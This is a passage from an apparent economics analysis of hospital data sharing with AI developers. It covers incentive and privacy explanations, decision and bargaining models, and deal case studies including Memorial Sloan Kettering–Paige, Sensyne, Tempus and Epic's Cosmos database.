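Hospitals could also swap data instead of selling it, but some would be tempted to contribute little and leave the collecting and cleaning to others. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) proposes that each pair of partners exchange data one for one, up to the size of the smaller contribution. A hospital with 10,000 clean scans would get 10,000 from a partner that holds 60,000. This removes the reward for freeloading but leaves the partner's other 50,000 scans unshared. Because an AI developer usually has no patients, it has no such data to swap and must offer money or something else the hospital wants.

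### Incentives or privacy?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer make the best-known case that incentives matter more than privacy. They begin by asking why hospitals use so little AI, and use their own heart attack model to rule out some common answers. At a threshold of $150,000 per year of life gained, the model's predictions implied that doctors should drop 62 percent of the tests they ordered. Hospitals should want such a tool whether they are paid a fee for each procedure or a fixed sum per patient. The first kind would profit from treating the high-risk patients whom doctors had failed to test, and the second would save money on the unnecessary tests. US regulators had approved hundreds of software and AI devices, and doctors at the hospital system that was preparing to try the model were eager to use it once they saw evidence that it helped.

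Mullainathan and Obermeyer accept that privacy is a concern, but they argue that de-identification and secure cloud systems are now good enough that it "cannot be the only barrier" to sharing data. They believe "the problem is incentives", because no single institution gains enough from opening its data to justify the work.

The evidence that hospitals lack an incentive to share comes mostly from the eight-year heart attack project, with its employees-only rule, and from the fees that vendors charge hospitals to retrieve their own images. The fees fit this explanation well, because a hospital that expected to earn money from its scans would have a reason to negotiate a better storage contract and would not overwrite old files to save space. The employees-only rule is weaker evidence, since a hospital worried about privacy would adopt the same rule. Privacy could also still be the largest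 barrier, even if it is not the only one.

A hospital may want an AI tool without wanting to supply data for it, because it can refuse every developer, wait for one of them to train the tool on other hospitals' patient data, and then buy it.

They have a stake in Dandelion Health, which gives hospitals a reason to share data and does the technical work. The company benefits if people accept that incentives are the problem, but running it has also given them direct experience of negotiating with hospitals. When they wrote, Dandelion had agreements with up to five large US health systems. According to Gichoya (2024), in *Comment on “Health Data Platforms”*, these systems get their data back cleaned and structured, along with a share of the revenue. The systems' participation is some evidence for the incentive explanation, although five willing systems are weak evidence about the many others.

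Gichoya, a radiologist at Emory University, wrote one of the three responses published with the chapter. In her account, hospitals became reluctant to share when they heard that data was "the new oil" and saw investors investing heavily in health AI. Later they learned how much it costs to prepare data, and sharing stopped being a priority. She also gives more weight to legal penalties than Mullainathan and Obermeyer do, and warns that platforms such as Dandelion can lock hospitals in or go out of business.

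Papyan and colleagues agree about incentives and complain that Nightingale, a non-profit research platform that Mullainathan and Obermeyer also worked on, offers too few. They suggest rewarding data donors, since machine learning contests have succeeded when they rewarded winners, as Netflix did when it paid $1 million for a better recommendation system. In the third comment, Eloundou and Mishkin stress that language models need high-quality and diverse data. Both are researchers at OpenAI, which is a possible buyer of such data.

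### A decision rule

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. A hospital that cares only about its own finances should share if

p + b > c + qL + k

- p is the payment it receives.
- b is its own benefit from sharing, such as early access to the tool. Anything it could get without sharing doesn't count.
- c is the cost of finding, cleaning and de-identifying the records.
- qL is the expected legal loss, which is the probability of a legal problem (q) times its cost (L).
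- k is the competitive loss, for instance from patients who move to a rival.

Suppose that, in millions of dollars, b = 1, c = 2, qL = 1 and k = 1. The hospital's costs total $4 million and its own benefit is $1 million, so the developer has to pay more than $3 million. That minimum would be the same even if the finished tool brought patients elsewhere $50 million worth of better health, because the inequality doesn't include their benefit. A developer that expected to earn only $2.5 million from the tool could not afford the data, and the deal would fail.

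Removing the obstacles one at a time shows how much each contributes:

| Situation | Payment the hospital needs |
|---|---|
| The original example | More than $3 million |
| No legal risk | More than $2 million |
| No legal risk or competitive loss | More than $1 million |
| The same, and the developer prepares the data at its own expense | None, because the hospital gains $1 million anyway |

The figures in this example are invented, and real hospitals will differ considerably. Even with complete legal protection, the hospital would still ask for $2 million. The cost of preparing the data matters more here than the law, which fits Gichoya's account of why hospitals lost interest. She estimates that a year of cloud computing for her own programme costs about $100,000, compared with $60,000 for on-site servers, before any spending on cleaning the records.

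Because data is non-rival, the hospital can prepare it once and license it to several developers, which can make the sum easier to reach. In the third row of the table, two developers paying $600,000 each would be enough. But each may offer less than it would for exclusive access, since its competitors will have the same scans.

The hospital also counts some costs that are not losses to society. If a patient moves to a rival hospital, the first hospital loses the revenue but the second gains it, and the patient may well be better off.

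Many hospitals are charities or public bodies, and they care about more than money. *Health Information Exchange, System Size and Information Silos* (Miller and Tucker, 2014) uses a similar rule for exchanging records between hospitals, but also values the quality of care. If the hospital in the example valued the $50 million benefit to outside patients at even 5 cents on the dollar, it would add $2.5 million to its side of the inequality and would then need only a little over $500,000. A hospital that says it serves the public but refuses such an offer either values outside patients very little or sees costs that the example leaves out.

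### Why rival hospitals keep data from each other

The best evidence on competitive loss concerns hospitals that send each other individual patients' records for treatment. Savage, Gaynor and Adler-Milstein (2019), in *Digital Health Data and Information Sharing*, argue that hospitals often profit from making this exchange difficult. A hospital that charges for each service needs to keep its profitable patients, and patients can leave more easily if their records go with them. US privacy law allows this exchange without the patient's written consent, so Savage and colleagues think regulators should check whether hospitals that cite the law when refusing are using it as a pretext.

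In a survey of people who lead efforts to exchange health data, 60 percent reported that hospitals at least occasionally engaged in information blocking, meaning practices that interfere with the exchange or use of electronic health information. Some hospital executives doubted that the problem existed. John Halamka, then chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, said, "I've never seen it. Find me one example."

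Miller and Tucker studied data exchange using survey answers from 4,060 US hospitals, mostly from 2007. Of the hospitals in a larger system, 68 percent exchanged data electronically with other hospitals in that system. Only 17 percent of all the hospitals exchanged data with hospitals outside their own system. Each additional hospital a system owned in the same region raised the chance of internal exchange by about 2 percentage points and lowered the chance of external exchange by 0.7 points.

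Miller and Tucker controlled for the software's age and maker, in case larger systems had older or less compatible software, and the pattern remained. It also held when they used each system's size in 1994, before electronic exchange was a consideration, to isolate the part of its current size unrelated to data. The drop in external exchange was steeper at specialty hospitals and at those that paid their staff above-average wages, which presumably had more to lose if a rival could use their test results. It also looked slightly steeper at hospitals whose patients' insurance let them go elsewhere freely, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

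A data exchange in Charleston, South Carolina, shows how hospitals can share records while protecting their business. It covered only emergency departments, where a doctor could view a patient's outside records for four hours but nobody could save them to the hospital's own system. Miller and Tucker quote a reporter to whom the exchange's founder said that the hospitals did not want anyone mining the data or luring patients away.

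Their fear has some basis. *Costs of Technological Frictions* (Dix, Moran and Nguyen, 2024) studied US Medicare patients from 2005 to 2019. When two hospitals came to use records software from the same company, which makes exchange easier, transfers between them rose by 8 percent and referrals by 9 to 10 percent. Hospitals did not send more patients elsewhere overall, so the additional patients must have been diverted from other hospitals. Patients benefited from the easier exchange, with readmissions falling by about 11 percent among those referred between the two hospitals.

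Jones and Tonetti estimate how much hoarding of this kind might harm a whole economy. In their model, a firm that sells data makes it more likely that a competitor will replace it. In the main numerical example, a firm that sold all its data would last about five years on average if nothing else put it out of business first. Firms therefore sell only 13 percent of their data, while the best level for society is 56 percent, even after counting the harm to privacy. People end up about 7 percent worse off than they could be. If consumers own the data and sell it themselves, this loss almost disappears.

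Jones and Tonetti present these numbers as an illustration, not an estimate, and the result depends heavily on the threat they assume. The remedy would also be hard to apply in hospitals, because one patient's scan is worth very little alone, and hospital staff would still have to find it, clean it and link it to what later happened to the patient.

Even competitors can all gain by sharing data. In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) design a contract that gives the firm with the most data everyone else's, and gives the smaller firms just enough to keep the balance between them. Suppose one firm's model makes a suitable offer to 60 percent of its customers and its rival's to 50 percent. If pooling lifts the first to 72 percent, the second gets enough data to reach 60 percent. Both improve by a fifth, so both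 make more sales without taking customers from each other. Colin-Mourre and colleagues tested the contract on data from a hotel recommendation service. The contract suits firms that compete mainly on the quality of their predictions, but patients choose hospitals for their location, doctors and insurance coverage, so a hospital could lose patients for reasons the contract cannot balance.

### Is an AI developer a rival?

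A hospital has less reason to fear a company that only sells software than a nearby hospital, because the company cannot admit patients. Miller and Tucker found no sign that larger hospital systems were less willing to exchange data with insurers, which do not compete with them for patients. More than half of all hospitals exchanged data with insurers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, when the threat of replacement is weak enough, firms sell more data than is good for society because they ignore the harm to people's privacy. Hospitals might likewise sell data too freely if they thought of AI developers purely as suppliers.

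Sharing can still hurt a hospital's competitive position. A developer may sell the resulting product to nearby hospitals, wiping out an advantage the first hospital had built up. Some academic hospitals start their own AI companies, so by sharing data they would be supplying a competitor. Outside analysis could also expose poor treatment, as the German experts feared.

A developer can also become a competitor. Gichoya points out that smartwatch makers already collect heart traces from healthy people, whom hospitals rarely see, and expects such companies to buy clinical data to link with their own. A company that could follow people both in and out of hospital might start offering some of the monitoring that hospitals now charge for. A hospital that sells it data today could lose business to it in ten years, though nobody can reliably quantify that risk.

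Refusing to share might not prevent the loss of business. If the developer can get similar data elsewhere, the hospital faces the same competition either way, so k in the decision rule should include only the business that the hospital would lose because it shared. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation for a company that publishes articles or videos. In one example, the publisher refuses to share, the AI company pays experts for replacement material, and the publisher loses all its users. If the publisher instead shares 68 percent of its content, paying the experts is no longer worthwhile for the AI company, and the publisher keeps 32 percent of its users. The publisher does better this way even though it has to pay the AI company to take the content.

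That result depends on there being a close substitute for the publisher's data. A hospital with ordinary chest X-rays is in a fairly similar position, since many others hold the same kind of scan. But 20 years of linked records on a rare disease have no close substitute, so a hospital that refuses to share them might keep a competing product off the market.

The findings on rival hospitals are good evidence that hospitals respond to commercial threats, but they don't show that hospitals see most AI developers as a threat. If a hospital refuses to share data with a company that sells only software, covers the preparation costs and accepts the legal risk, competition is probably not the main reason, and the hospital may expect a better offer later.

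### Why waiting can pay

Nobody knows what a hospital's records will be worth in five years. Better AI methods could make old scans far more valuable, or developers could learn to do without them. When a decision is hard to reverse and more information is coming, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value.

Suppose a developer offers the hospital that needs more than $3 million a payment of $5 million today for permanent, exclusive rights. Next year the best offer will be either $9 million or $1 million, with equal probability, so it will also average $5 million. If the hospital accepts now, it gains $2 million. If it waits, it has an even chance of gaining $6 million or refusing the low offer and gaining nothing, for an average gain of $3 million. Waiting is better even though the average offer is no higher, because the hospital can refuse a low offer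 next year but can't undo a sale made today.

This gives a hospital a reason to refuse an offer that more than covers its costs. To an outsider, the refusal would look much like fear of the law or inertia, but the hospital's response to new terms should show the difference. A hospital that is waiting for a better price should find a short, non-exclusive licence much more attractive than a permanent sale, because it can sell again if prices rise. The licence doesn't preserve the full value of waiting, since the developer keeps whatever its model has learned and may not need to buy again.

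A hospital can also lose by waiting. Scans from outdated machines may lose value, and the developer may sign with another hospital. Patients who would have benefited from an earlier tool also lose, but their loss mostly doesn't affect the hospital's finances. Gichoya's history suggests that some hospitals waited too long. They held on to their data when excitement about it was highest, and by the time she wrote, many had stopped giving it much attention.

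### Buying data unseen

A developer can't easily tell what a dataset is worth before using it. A hospital may promise 200,000 scans linked to later cancer diagnoses, but a tenth might be duplicates, and the links might be missing for everyone who moved away. The surest test is to train a model on the scans and see how well it works. By then the developer has most of what it would be paying for, so the hospital has good reason to refuse the test until it has a contract.

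This uncertainty can keep the best data off the market. Suppose half of all hospitals hold scans worth $6 million to a developer, half hold scans worth $2 million, and the developer cannot tell them apart. It should offer no more than the average, $4 million. If sharing would cost a hospital with good scans $5 million, it will refuse, even though a price of $5.5 million would leave both sides better off. If enough hospitals with good scans drop out, the developer will realise that most of the remaining scans are poor and cut its offer towards $2 million.

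The hospital knows more than the developer about its records but less about what a model trained on them could earn. A hospital offered $4 million may suspect that the developer knows the scans are worth $40 million, and the developer's eagerness to sign will make the hospital more suspicious.

A sample of 1,000 scans would help the developer somewhat by revealing duplicates and missing labels. But if a rare tumour appears in one scan in 5,000, the sample will probably contain no examples of it, and those may be the cases the developer wants most. A secure data environment allows a fuller test, because the developer can train a trial model there and leave it behind if the two sides don't agree on a price. Someone still has to prepare the data first, and if the deal falls through, the hospital may have spent its $2 million for nothing.

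The two sides can instead link the payment to how well the product sells, so that they don't have to agree in advance on what the data is worth. The hospital then earns more if its scans turn out to be valuable, but it also takes on part of the developer's risk. If a start-up developer fails before it sells anything, the hospital gets no payment.

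## What have hospitals obtained when they did make deals?

Hospitals that gave companies access to their records have mostly received shares in young companies, software, or money towards the cost of preparing the data. Some of those shares later lost nearly all their value. Hospitals accepted these terms partly because they are typically in a weak bargaining position.

### How the two sides reach a price

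A deal is possible when the most the developer would pay exceeds the least the hospital would accept. Both limits depend on each side's outside option, which is what it would get without a deal. Suppose a hospital needs at least $3 million to cover its costs, and a developer expects to earn $10 million from a product trained on the hospital's scans. If the developer could earn $6 million using another hospital's scans, it will pay at most $4 million for these. The price will fall between $3 million and $4 million, and two equally patient negotiators might settle on $3.5 million.

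If there were no other scans, the developer would pay up to $10 million, and the midpoint would rise to $6.5 million. A second developer's offer of $3.8 million would also help the hospital, because the hospital would then accept nothing less from the first.

Developers usually have good alternatives to any one hospital because many hospitals hold similar records. Suppose that pooling the records of n similar hospitals is worth log₂(n) million dollars more than having one hospital's records. Each doubling then adds $1 million, and pooling 100 hospitals' records adds $6.64 million. The hundredth hospital contributes log₂(100) − log₂(99) ≈ 0.0145 million dollars, or about $14,500, which is 0.2 percent of that total.

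A developer that already has the other 99 hospitals' records would therefore pay the last hospital no more than $14,500. If each hospital bargained alone as if it were the last, and got half of the value it added, the hundred would receive about $725,000 in total. A body that bargained for all hundred could withhold the whole $6.64 million in value. If it also got half, the hospitals would receive $3.32 million, more than four times as much for the same records.

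Such a body needs nearly everyone to join. If 50 of the hundred held out together, the developer could still pool the other 50 for $5.64 million, a loss of only 15 percent. Truveta, a US company that a group of health systems set up to pool and license their de-identified records, is a partial version, but many American hospitals don't belong to it. Hospitals that compete for patients may also violate competition law if they set a price together.

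The example does not apply when hospitals are not interchangeable. A centre that treats 40 of a country's 60 patients with a rare cancer adds far more than 0.2 percent, and an archive with decades of outcomes may have no substitute. The value of pooled data also may not grow logarithmically. It might stop growing after 20 hospitals, or jump once there are enough cases to satisfy a regulator.

There is some evidence that developers can do without data from most hospitals. *The Genetic Data Market* (Spector-Bagdady, 2025) cites a 2020 finding that more than 70 percent of medical AI algorithms were trained on data from California, Massachusetts and New York. Those states have many academic hospitals, so hospitals elsewhere had little to bargain with, even if the models worked less well on their patients.

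Spector-Bagdady also thinks academic institutions bargain badly because they leave negotiations to individual researchers. She draws on 23 interviews with US academic geneticists and a survey of almost 300 more. When these researchers chose a database, they cared more about easy access and size than about later limits on publishing or sharing. She wants institutions to set common terms, and cites the bans on drug company sales representatives that Yale, Stanford and two other universities introduced in the early 2000s, which many hospitals followed. This is only indirect evidence about what a hospital could charge for data, because the bans concerned access to doctors and the geneticists were mostly using data rather than selling it.

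She is also less optimistic about hospitals' bargaining power than she used to be. She once argued that the $12 billion or more that academic medical centres received from the National Institutes of Health gave them more power than they were using. But the government has since cut research funding, and companies own much of the computing power that researchers need. The University of Michigan reports access to 300 graphics processors, while OpenAI has 16,000 at its Texas site alone.

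### Four deals compared

| Deal | What the company received | What the hospital obtained | Who had the resulting models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige | Exclusive use of an archive of 25 million tissue slides | About 9 percent of the company and research funding | Paige, which published some of them |
| Cambridge University Hospitals and Sensyne | Non-exclusive access to 3 million de-identified records | 2.6 percent of the company, up to £350,000 a year and a royalty | Sensyne |
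| Ascension and Google | Identifiable records, for work on Ascension's behalf | Services; no known payment for the data | Unclear |
| US hospitals and Tempus | De-identified records, often through testing and other services | Mostly services, and some licence fees | Tempus |

Google gave the University of Chicago a permanent licence to use the trained models, but none of these hospitals is known to have received a similar licence.

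### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige

The logarithm example fails for the archive at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, where pathologists had built up slides and diagnoses over 60 years. In 2018 Paige, a start-up founded by three hospital insiders, announced that it had $25 million in venture capital and exclusive use of the archive. The licence ran for eight years, according to the NYS Science & Technology Law Center.

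ProPublica and the *New York Times* reported that the hospital did not seek rival bids or an independent valuation. It relied on some of the investors to value the licence, with guidance from hedge fund leaders on its board. One founder chaired the hospital's pathology department, another ran a research laboratory there, and the third sat on the board's executive committee. Three more board members invested. Richard Beattie, the board's honorary chairman, said "We were desperate" and that the three invested because nobody else would.

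Both explanations for the price could be partly right. The insiders had an obvious interest in cheap access, and US charities must not hand assets to insiders for less than they are worth. But if outside investors had turned the project down, the archive may have been worth less in 2018 than its size suggested.

Some pathologists learned of the deal online and objected that the founders would profit from decades of their colleagues' work. One circulated a mocking company song. Doctors also asked whether patients had agreed. Memorial Sloan Kettering said that 30 to 40 percent of patients typically do not consent to such sharing, and that staff would remove personal information from those patients' images and notes before sharing them. The hospital also said in a statement that the slides never left the hospital, that Paige received only digital images and diagnostic data without identifiers,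 and that any income from its stake would go back into research. The department chairman said he would give up his shares. The hospital also changed the theme of a fund-raising campaign it had called "Harnessing Big Data", according to KFF Health News' *Sloan Kettering Pivots Away From Highlighting Artificial Intelligence In Fundraising Campaign*.

Paige later raised more than $220 million and won approval for its software in Europe and the US. In 2025 Tempus agreed to buy it for $81.25 million, mostly in Tempus stock. According to MedTech Dive, that price was less than 40 percent of the money Paige was known to have raised. If the hospital still held 9 percent and all shareholders received the same terms, its share would have been worth about $7.3 million, or 29 cents for each slide in the archive. The actual amount may well have been much less, because new funding rounds normally shrink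 early shareholders' stakes and venture investors often have the right to be paid first.

The hospital got some benefit beyond the shares. Paige trained a model called Virchow on 1.5 million of the hospital's slides and made it available online, so other researchers, including the hospital's own, can build on it. The relationship also continued after the sale. Tempus (2026) lists Memorial Sloan Kettering as a partner in a new open-source consortium for digital pathology.

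### The NHS trusts and Sensyne

Sensyne Health, a British company that analysed patient records for drug research, paid hospitals in shares, annual payments and royalties. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Ethical application of AI aims to improve patient care and treatment* describes one agreement, under which the hospital received 4,285,714 shares, up to £350,000 a year for five years, and a royalty on whatever Sensyne earned from the research. The shares issued to Cambridge and four other trusts around that time were to bring the NHS's total stake in the company to 16.2 percent.

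The annual payments were the only part with a predictable value. They came to at most £1.75 million, or about 58 pence per patient record, and Cambridge was to spend them on the computer systems it needed to prepare the data. Its profit therefore depended on the shares and the royalty. The hospital's announcement does not give a value for the shares, but their number is exactly what £3 million would buy at 70 pence each, which suggests that the two sides calculated it that way.

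Cambridge signed with Sensyne in December 2021, when the company was already in trouble. Sensyne had been worth £225 million when it joined the stock market in 2018, according to City A.M.'s *Peer-backed technology firm Sensyne Health plots FTSE departure as financial issues escalate*, but its revenue grew more slowly than expected and its shares fell to 17 pence. In April 2022 it announced a rescue that would take it off the market and greatly dilute existing shareholders' stakes. The price fell another 90 percent in 90 minutes, BusinessCloud reported. Cambridge could not sell because it had agreed to hold its shares for two years.

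Becker's Hospital Review reported that when the shares fell, Oxford's university and hospital together lost about $11.1 million and Chelsea and Westminster Hospital lost $6.5 million. These were largely paper losses, since the hospitals had received the shares in exchange for data. Each had started with a stake of about $6 million, so the larger figure probably includes gains made before the fall.

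The collapse gave the trusts some leverage. medConfidential (2022) wrote to them that they could vote to have their stakes wiped out, or end their data agreements. Sensyne depended on patient data and could hardly have survived if all the trusts had left. It promised them new commercial terms reflecting the value of their data, but there is little sign that Cambridge got them. Cambridge University Hospitals' *Our agreement with Arcturis*, which uses the company's new name, still lists the shares, payments and royalty of the original contract.

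Cambridge kept better control over its data than over its investment. For each request, Arcturis must explain the purpose, the expected benefit to patients, and when it will delete the data. If the hospital approves, its own analysts extract the records and remove the identifying details. Cambridge also leaves out patients who opted out of research under the national scheme, although the scheme does not require this for de-identified data. The agreement is non-exclusive, so the hospital can offer the same records to someone else, which Memorial Sloan Kettering could not do during the term of its licence.

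### Payment in services

Ascension, a large US health system, gave Google's engineers identifiable patient records for machine learning projects as part of Project Nightingale, which the *Wall Street Journal* revealed in 2019. The two worked under a business associate agreement, in which the hospital normally pays the company. The federal health department began an inquiry into whether they had followed privacy law. O'Reilly wrote in *Google-Ascension deal comes as concerns rise on use of health data* that the deal raised the question of whether companies should be able to use records received this way to build AI products for sale.

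If a supplier can learn from the records it is paid to process, the hospital has given away something valuable without negotiating a price for it. The patients suing Dayton Children's Hospital over its AI scribe allege roughly this kind of exchange.

Tempus built a large business on services: sequencing patients' tumours, matching patients to drug trials, and cleaning and de-identifying hospitals' records. According to its 2024 share prospectus, more than 2,000 health care institutions ordered its products and services, and about 450 data connections supplied it with records, many in near real time. It paid for hospital data under only "a limited number of paid license agreements", though it sometimes covered the cost of building a connection. It kept broad rights to sell most of the de-identified data and could license the same record to many customers.

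According to the prospectus, Tempus sequenced samples from about 7,500 patients in 2018 and had earned $66.2 million from them by the end of 2023. Only $9 million of that was payment for the tests. The other $57.2 million, or roughly $7,600 per patient, came from licensing the data and from related services such as trial matching.

Hospitals could not necessarily have charged this much for their data. Tempus spent $17.4 million on the sequencing alone, and then had to clean the records, link them to outcomes and find buyers. It reported losses of $214 million in 2023 and $245 million in 2025, when its data and applications business brought in $316.4 million. A hospital with raw notes and no genetic results would have had a much less valuable product. Still, the hospitals supplied part of what Tempus was selling, and most had exchanged it for services without a separate price for the data.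 A hospital that values the tests and trial matching highly may have done well from the exchange, but it cannot easily check.

Sales of this data are growing. Tempus signed about $200 million of new data and software licences in the second quarter of 2026, with buyers including BioNTech and Daiichi Sankyo, and delivered the first version of a cancer model to AstraZeneca. Nearly 25% of its data and applications revenue that quarter came from related parties, meaning organisations with close ties to Tempus, so the figures are an imperfect guide to what an independent buyer would pay. Tempus's accounts showed that it owed $2.7 million in data licensing fees at the end of June. This was the balance on one day, so it doesn't show how much Tempus pays its suppliers over a year.

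The Mayo Clinic gave de-identified records to 16 digital companies in two years, according to the Lown Institute's *At Mayo Clinic, sharing patient data with companies fuels AI innovation*. A hospital with 16 partners loses less when one fails, but without knowing the terms of the deals, it is hard to say whether Mayo also got a better price.

### Deals with the largest AI developers

The hospital deals that leading AI developers announced in 2026 were for hospitals to use AI tools. In July, Sheba Medical Center in Israel became OpenAI's first hospital partner outside the US when it agreed to deploy ChatGPT for Healthcare among its clinical, research and administrative staff (Pennic, 2026, *Sheba Medical Center Partners with OpenAI in First International ChatGPT for Healthcare*). PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026) groups this deal with those that Cedars-Sinai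 and Mount Sinai made with OpenEvidence, which makes an AI tool for doctors.

The hospital is the customer in these deals, so they are not evidence of what a frontier developer would pay to train on patient records. Hospitals and developers may have signed training licences privately, since such contracts are often secret. The University of Michigan's partnership with OpenAI is a different kind of deal, part of a programme that offers universities $50 million in research funding and access to computing. Spector-Bagdady presents it as support for academic research, not a purchase of records.

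### What a health record is worth

Known prices vary too widely for an average to be meaningful. The Washington State file that Latanya Sweeney matched to newspaper reports cost $50. Cambridge was due up to 58 pence per patient in cash, plus its shares and royalty. Tempus earned thousands of dollars per patient from records that combined genetic results with treatment and outcomes. In 2015 the drug company Genentech made a $60 million deal with 23andMe, a consumer DNA-testing company that held more samples from people with Parkinson's disease than anyone else.

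Much of the difference comes from scarcity and preparation. Anyone could buy the Washington file, so nobody would pay much for a copy, whereas Genentech had no other source of Parkinson's samples as large. The figures also differ because some are the price of one copy and others are total earnings from many customers over several years.

Data brokers, which collect records from many sources and resell them, affect what hospitals can charge, though they rarely publish their own prices. IQVIA, one of the largest, reports holding about 400 million anonymous patient records, so a drug company that wants ordinary prescription histories has little need to approach a single hospital. Metnick and Rozier-Byrd call the resale of de-identified hospital data "large and lucrative" but do not say how much of the money reaches hospitals. They say drug companies use the data to plan trials and refine their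 marketing.

### Is refusing to share a negotiating tactic?

A hospital that withholds data to get a better price can be expected to make a counteroffer, look for other bidders, and sign when the terms improve. None of the deals described here clearly followed that pattern.

The chairman of Memorial Sloan Kettering's pathology department told colleagues that Google had asked for the hospital's slides twice and that the hospital had refused. Beattie said there had never been serious conversations with Google. If the chairman was right, the hospital refused Google and later gave Paige exclusive access, so patient privacy alone is unlikely to explain the refusal. But if the hospital had been holding out for money, it would have invited other bids before signing with Paige. It may have preferred a company that its own people partly controlled.

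The Royal Free obtained a stricter contract from DeepMind in 2016, but only after public criticism and after it had handed over the data. The Sensyne trusts had a good opportunity to threaten to leave in 2022, but at least one of them, Cambridge, stayed on its published terms.

Researchers who withhold data also tend to give reasons other than price. Spector-Bagdady cites an older survey in which over 10 percent of geneticists admitted to intentionally withholding data. Of those, 80 percent said the data took too much effort to produce, 64 percent wanted to protect a junior colleague's chance to publish, and 53 percent wanted to protect their own. These geneticists were mostly refusing other scientists, who had little money to offer, so a hospital dealing with a rich company might behave differently.

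Bargaining therefore looks like a weak explanation for most refusals, though successful bargaining would be hard to detect. A hospital that held out for a better price and got it has little reason to tell its patients, and one that would refuse at any price may never get an offer high enough to show this. Memorial Sloan Kettering may soon provide a better test, because an eight-year licence that began in 2017 or 2018 would have run out in 2025 or 2026 unless the two sides extended it. If the hospital now invited several companies to bid for the same archive, their offers would show how much it gave up by not seeking competing bids the first time.

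## How did Epic come to hold records that outside developers cannot buy?

The hospitals that made deals with Paige and Sensyne expected shares or money in return, but more than 2,000 hospitals have supplied patient records to Epic Systems without payment. Epic, a private company in Verona, Wisconsin, is the main supplier of electronic record systems to American hospitals. It pools records from its customers in a research database called Cosmos. Staff at the contributing hospitals can study the pooled records, but AI developers can't buy a copy.

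### How Epic became the main supplier

Public money did much to build Epic's position. The HITECH Act of 2009 gave hospitals billions of dollars to adopt electronic records. Batt and Appelbaum (2025), in *Financialization through Health IT, Part I*, argue that the resulting rush favoured companies that already had a product to sell, because there was no similar subsidy for start-ups. According to The Source on Healthcare's *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*, the government paid for systems with technical features that only a few companies, including Epic, could deliver. Batt and Appelbaum add that the leading vendors often kept their position by charging high fees to connect to their systems or by obstructing the exchange of records.

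Epic earned $4.9 billion in 2023. *Epic Interoperability Antitrust Risk*, a note from the investment research firm Sacra, puts Epic's share of US acute care hospitals at about 42 percent in August 2025. Its share of patients is much higher, since a single visit to any hospital or clinic that uses Epic creates a record. Epic says on its website that its customers treat more than 280 million people in the US. The state of Texas, which is suing Epic, puts the number of patients at more than 325 million, or roughly 90 percent of the population.

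### How Cosmos works

According to Epic's *Cosmos* page, the pool now covers 310 million patients from 2,358 hospitals, some of them outside the US, and 52,500 clinics. Advocate Health (2026), a large hospital system that announced in February that it was adopting Cosmos, reports that the pool contains 18.3 billion patient encounters, or about 60 per patient.

Under ECU Health's *Cosmos License Agreement* (2025), a contract posted by a health system in North Carolina, a hospital's software sends Epic selected data from all patient encounters. The data are sent as a limited data set, which leaves out names but can keep dates and ZIP codes. Epic merges the records of patients who have visited several hospitals. According to Yale School of Public Health's *Epic Cosmos* (2025), a guide for researchers, the de-identified version has shifted dates, leaves out detailed locations and does not show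 which hospital a record came from. Epic calls what users see "fully deidentified", though Yale's guide also describes it as a limited data set, which is a looser standard.

Most users work with a query tool that returns totals, such as how many women over 70 on a particular drug later broke a hip. Researchers who take extra courses, which Stanford Medicine prices at about $400 to $800, can analyse individual patients' records on a computer system that Epic provides. The records include diagnoses, drugs, laboratory results, clinical notes and some genetic findings. Yale's list of contents has no scans or heart traces, so a company that wants to train a cancer detector on chest scans would need another source even if Epic gave it access.

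The universities' guides and the contract set four main limits:

- **Export.** No patient-level data may leave. Stanford's researchers can take out only summary files or images, after someone at Epic has checked them by hand. Yale tells its researchers not to report exact counts below 10.
- **Funding.** Users must disclose who is paying for their work. A hospital can do research with its own money freely, and projects funded by governments or charities get a faster review. Epic has to approve privately funded research, in consultation with the hospitals' council, and may charge the funder.
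- **Purpose.** The contract rules out advertising and research done mainly for commercial gain.
- **Outsiders.** Yale's affiliated partners may need extra review by the council. People from outside, such as drug company employees and contractors, normally get no access, although they can ask the council for an exception.

Hospitals can be stricter than Epic. UC Davis Health allows only internally funded projects for now, which excludes even federal grants.

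A drug company can therefore pay for a study and receive the findings, which may be all it needs if it wants to know how patients on its product fared. Epic passes part of the fee on to some or all of the contributing hospitals. An AI developer needs either the records or a model trained on them, and under the rules it has no ordinary way to get either.

### Who can train a model on the pool?

The Cosmos Governing Council has fifteen members elected by the participating organisations, according to Epic's *Cosmos Governance* page. The council oversees the rules and judges complaints about misuse. Changing the rules requires both a majority of the council and Epic's agreement. But the contract also lets Epic revise the governance arrangements themselves "from time to time", so the council's veto is less secure than Epic's.

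Letting in an outside company is harder still. The council has to recommend it, and both Epic and a majority of the participating organisations have to agree. Even if a developer persuaded 500 hospitals individually, Epic could still keep it out of the pool.

Hospital researchers can train only small models inside Cosmos. The machine Yale describes has an eight-core processor, 32 gigabytes of memory and 20 gigabytes of file storage, much like a good laptop. That is enough for a statistical model that predicts which patients are likely to return to hospital within a month, but far too little for a large neural network. The finished model would probably have to stay in Cosmos, because researchers can take out only summary tables and images.

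Epic has much more freedom. The contract lets Epic use the pool to improve its own software, "especially analytics and research capabilities", and Epic has trained a model called Comet on Cosmos data to predict patients' future medical events. If a hospital wants to use the pool to develop a new product, the contract requires Epic and the council only to discuss the request.

### Why hospitals that refuse AI companies join Cosmos

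Hospitals that join Cosmos accept contract terms that they would probably reject from a start-up. Each hospital grants Epic and the other users a perpetual and irrevocable licence, so its records stay in the pool after it leaves. The principles that Cole and colleagues drew up for academic hospitals call instead for agreements that are time-limited and revocable. Epic's total liability to the hospital is capped at $100,000. If the hospital's patients sue over how the council oversaw the pool, the hospital has to cover the council's and Epic's costs, as far as the law allows.

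One possible explanation is that hospitals trust a supplier they already have. A hospital that runs on Epic uses its software to handle identifiable records every day, so sending Epic a copy without names adds less risk than sending one to a stranger. That may be enough to satisfy the hospital's privacy officer, but the leaders whom Jackson and colleagues interviewed still worried about what vendors do with the data.

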